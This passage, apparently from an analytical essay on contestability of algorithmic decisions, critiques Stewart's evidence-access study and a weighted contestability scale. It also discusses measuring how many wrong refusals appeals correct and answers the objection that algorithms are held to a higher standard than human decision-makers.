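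These figures are less impressive than they look, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart was also the only coder and counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a case could count as having evidence partly because it was a good case. Two of the paper's tables give different counts of the challengers who lost without evidence, 10 in one and 12 in the other. The study is more convincing in showing that full access does not guarantee a win. In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access and still lost, because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

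To fill the gap between explanation and evidence, Stewart proposes a right to test the model. Someone who receives an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the same version of the model. In Stewart's example, an employer's system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Stewart would also allow an appeal if a change that should be irrelevant moved someone by more than 15 percentile points, but would let regulators adjust such thresholds.

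Priya can already do this with her scorecard, as often as she likes and without asking anyone. She can't compare herself with similar applicants, because that requires other people's records. Stewart found that such comparisons also helped people win. Operators could also rig such tests, which Stewart compares to fraud in vehicle emissions testing. Calculating the score by hand avoids that problem, but the running software may not match the published formula, as the OxRec case showed.

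### Scales and checklists

Most frameworks for responsible AI do not explicitly cover contestability and tend to treat it as part of transparency or fairness, according to *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024). *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring it directly, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines eight properties. An operator scores these properties with a questionnaire. The paper illustrates the scale with a hospital system that looks for disease in chest X-rays.

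| Property | Weight | X-ray system's marks | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability of the model | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Who can contest | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceable records | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Safeguards against retaliation or harm | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
| Whether challenges lead to changes | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Audits | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contesting | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
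| Quality of explanations, as users rate them | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.551** |

A score of 0.551 seems too high, because patients cannot contest the system's results at all and the hospital has no formal appeal process. Moreira and colleagues describe the safeguards as minimal, but safeguards can only be scored 0 or 1, so they get full marks. The total of 0.927 for an improved version of the system is wrong because it includes full credit for who can contest, although the raw mark is still 1 of 2. With half credit, the total would be 0.867.

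The larger problem is that the scale adds up marks for things that depend on one another. An agency with a readable formula and nothing else would score 0.30, while one with a secret formula and an easy appeal open to everyone would earn only 0.19 for that appeal. According to Stewart, a single missing stage can defeat the whole challenge, so a high mark for explanation should not make up for a missing forum. Operators would learn more from the eight separate marks than from the total.

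Moreira and colleagues chose the scale's weights themselves and scored their own examples. They acknowledge that the assessments are subjective and may not apply in every field. They do not test whether systems with higher scores correct more mistakes, which users of the scale would most want to know.

Alfrink and colleagues offer a design checklist instead of a score. Huang and Grote contrast their own narrow definition of contestability with this group's broader one, which requires that people can intervene throughout a system's life, including while developers are still building it. Alfrink and colleagues say an operator should provide five features: safeguards against harmful behaviour, some control over automated decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. The checklist also includes six working practices, such as involving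 affected people in the design and monitoring results after launch. It is based on a review of academic papers, many of whose proposals had not been tested in practice, and the checklist itself was left for later work to test.

A county could use the list to see that the PSA's published table provides an explanation and a tool for outsiders but no way to request a review. The list doesn't specify what a review should cover. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that governments, or failing that the decision-makers themselves, set the policy on what people may contest and what kind of review they get. An agency that sets narrow limits could meet every item on the list and still refuse to hear any complaint about the instrument's weights.

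### Counting the mistakes that get corrected

A more direct approach is to measure what happens to wrong decisions. Suppose a benefits agency refuses 10,000 claims in a year, 400 claimants appeal, and 240 of them win. The appeal rate is 4% and the reversal rate is 60%, but neither figure shows whether the system works. The appeal rate may be low because most refusals are sound, or because claimants don't know they can appeal. The Dublin court experiment suggested that a reassuring explanation might also lower the appeal rate without improving any decisions.

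The missing figure is the number of wrong refusals. The agency could have independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of 500 refusals without seeing the original result. If they find 50 mistakes, about 1,000 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, and appeals corrected roughly 24% of them. That percentage measures contestability much better than either rate alone. An agency could compare it before and after publishing its formula, or publish in some offices a year earlier than in others, which would test fairly directly whether publication helps.

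Without such a sample, appeal figures can disprove a claim of accuracy but cannot confirm one. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes this argument about online platforms that remove users' posts. If a platform removes a million posts and says that 99% of the removals were right, that implies about 10,000 mistakes. If it reversed 15,000 removals on appeal, the claim would be false, however few people appealed. If it reversed 500, the claim could be true or false, because most of the wronged users might not have appealed. The benefits agency's 240 reversals would disprove a claim that 99% of its 10,000 refusals were right.

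Reversals on appeal are evidence of contestability only if each one corrects a real mistake and is not a gesture of goodwill. To check this, *Accounting for Trust and Safety* recommends that reviewers judge a sample of successful appeals again under the original standard, without being told how the appeals ended. It also recommends that platforms report what share of their decisions people could appeal.

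In Idaho, reviewers raised 62% of the care budgets they reviewed. This reversal rate suggests that the tool often set budgets too low, but it doesn't show how often, because the reviewers may have seen the most doubtful cases. The corrections stopped when the state ended the reviews, so anyone who judged the tool by reversals alone would have thought it had improved.

An agency should also count the days from a complaint to a corrected decision. It should include cases that are still open, because leaving them out hides the longest delays. Rodríguez, for example, was still waiting after four months. A correction after Dana's trial would come too late to help her, so a court should also count how many people it detained while their complaints were pending. Any measure of cost should include what challengers spend. Priya could find her mistake by hand, but the Idaho lawyers had to pay experts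 even after they had the formula.

### The double-standard objection

Huang and Grote report critics' objection that a right to explanation demands far more transparency from algorithms than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now provides. A loan officer may refuse someone on a hunch and write "insufficient credit history" on the form. If a bank has to provide test queries, alternative models and a caseworker in order to use a scoring system, it may keep the loan officer instead, even if the officer makes more mistakes and treats people less equally.

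Stewart gives three reasons for treating algorithms differently. First, they apply the same rule to thousands of people, so one fault can harm many. Second, nobody can cross-examine them. Third, their exact scores allow exact tests, such as changing a graduation year and seeing whether the score changes. *Responsible AI Question Bank* similarly argues that the scale and complexity of AI decisions make it hard for people to object.

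The argument from scale is the most convincing. The argument about cross-examination is weaker, because the people who built and chose a formula can testify, as Idaho's officials did under oath. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about algorithms than about human decisions, because exact tests make that evidence easier to get. Anyone can rerun a scorecard with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer's decision.

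Cost is also the strongest ground for the objection. Training 100 alternative models or paying for caseworkers is expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is tolerable. They reply that the critics' alternatives have drawbacks too. For example, if independent bodies approved models as regulators approve medicines, the individual would have no part in the process. But the objection hardly applies to a short scorecard that already exists, because publishing it costs almost nothing and it is too simple for complexity to justify withholding it.

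A double standard can also be removed by asking officials to explain their decisions, instead of demanding less of algorithms. The racial gap in Kentucky judges' overrides is a reason to do so. If a judge detains Dana despite a low score, a written reason from the judge would help her more than the point table.
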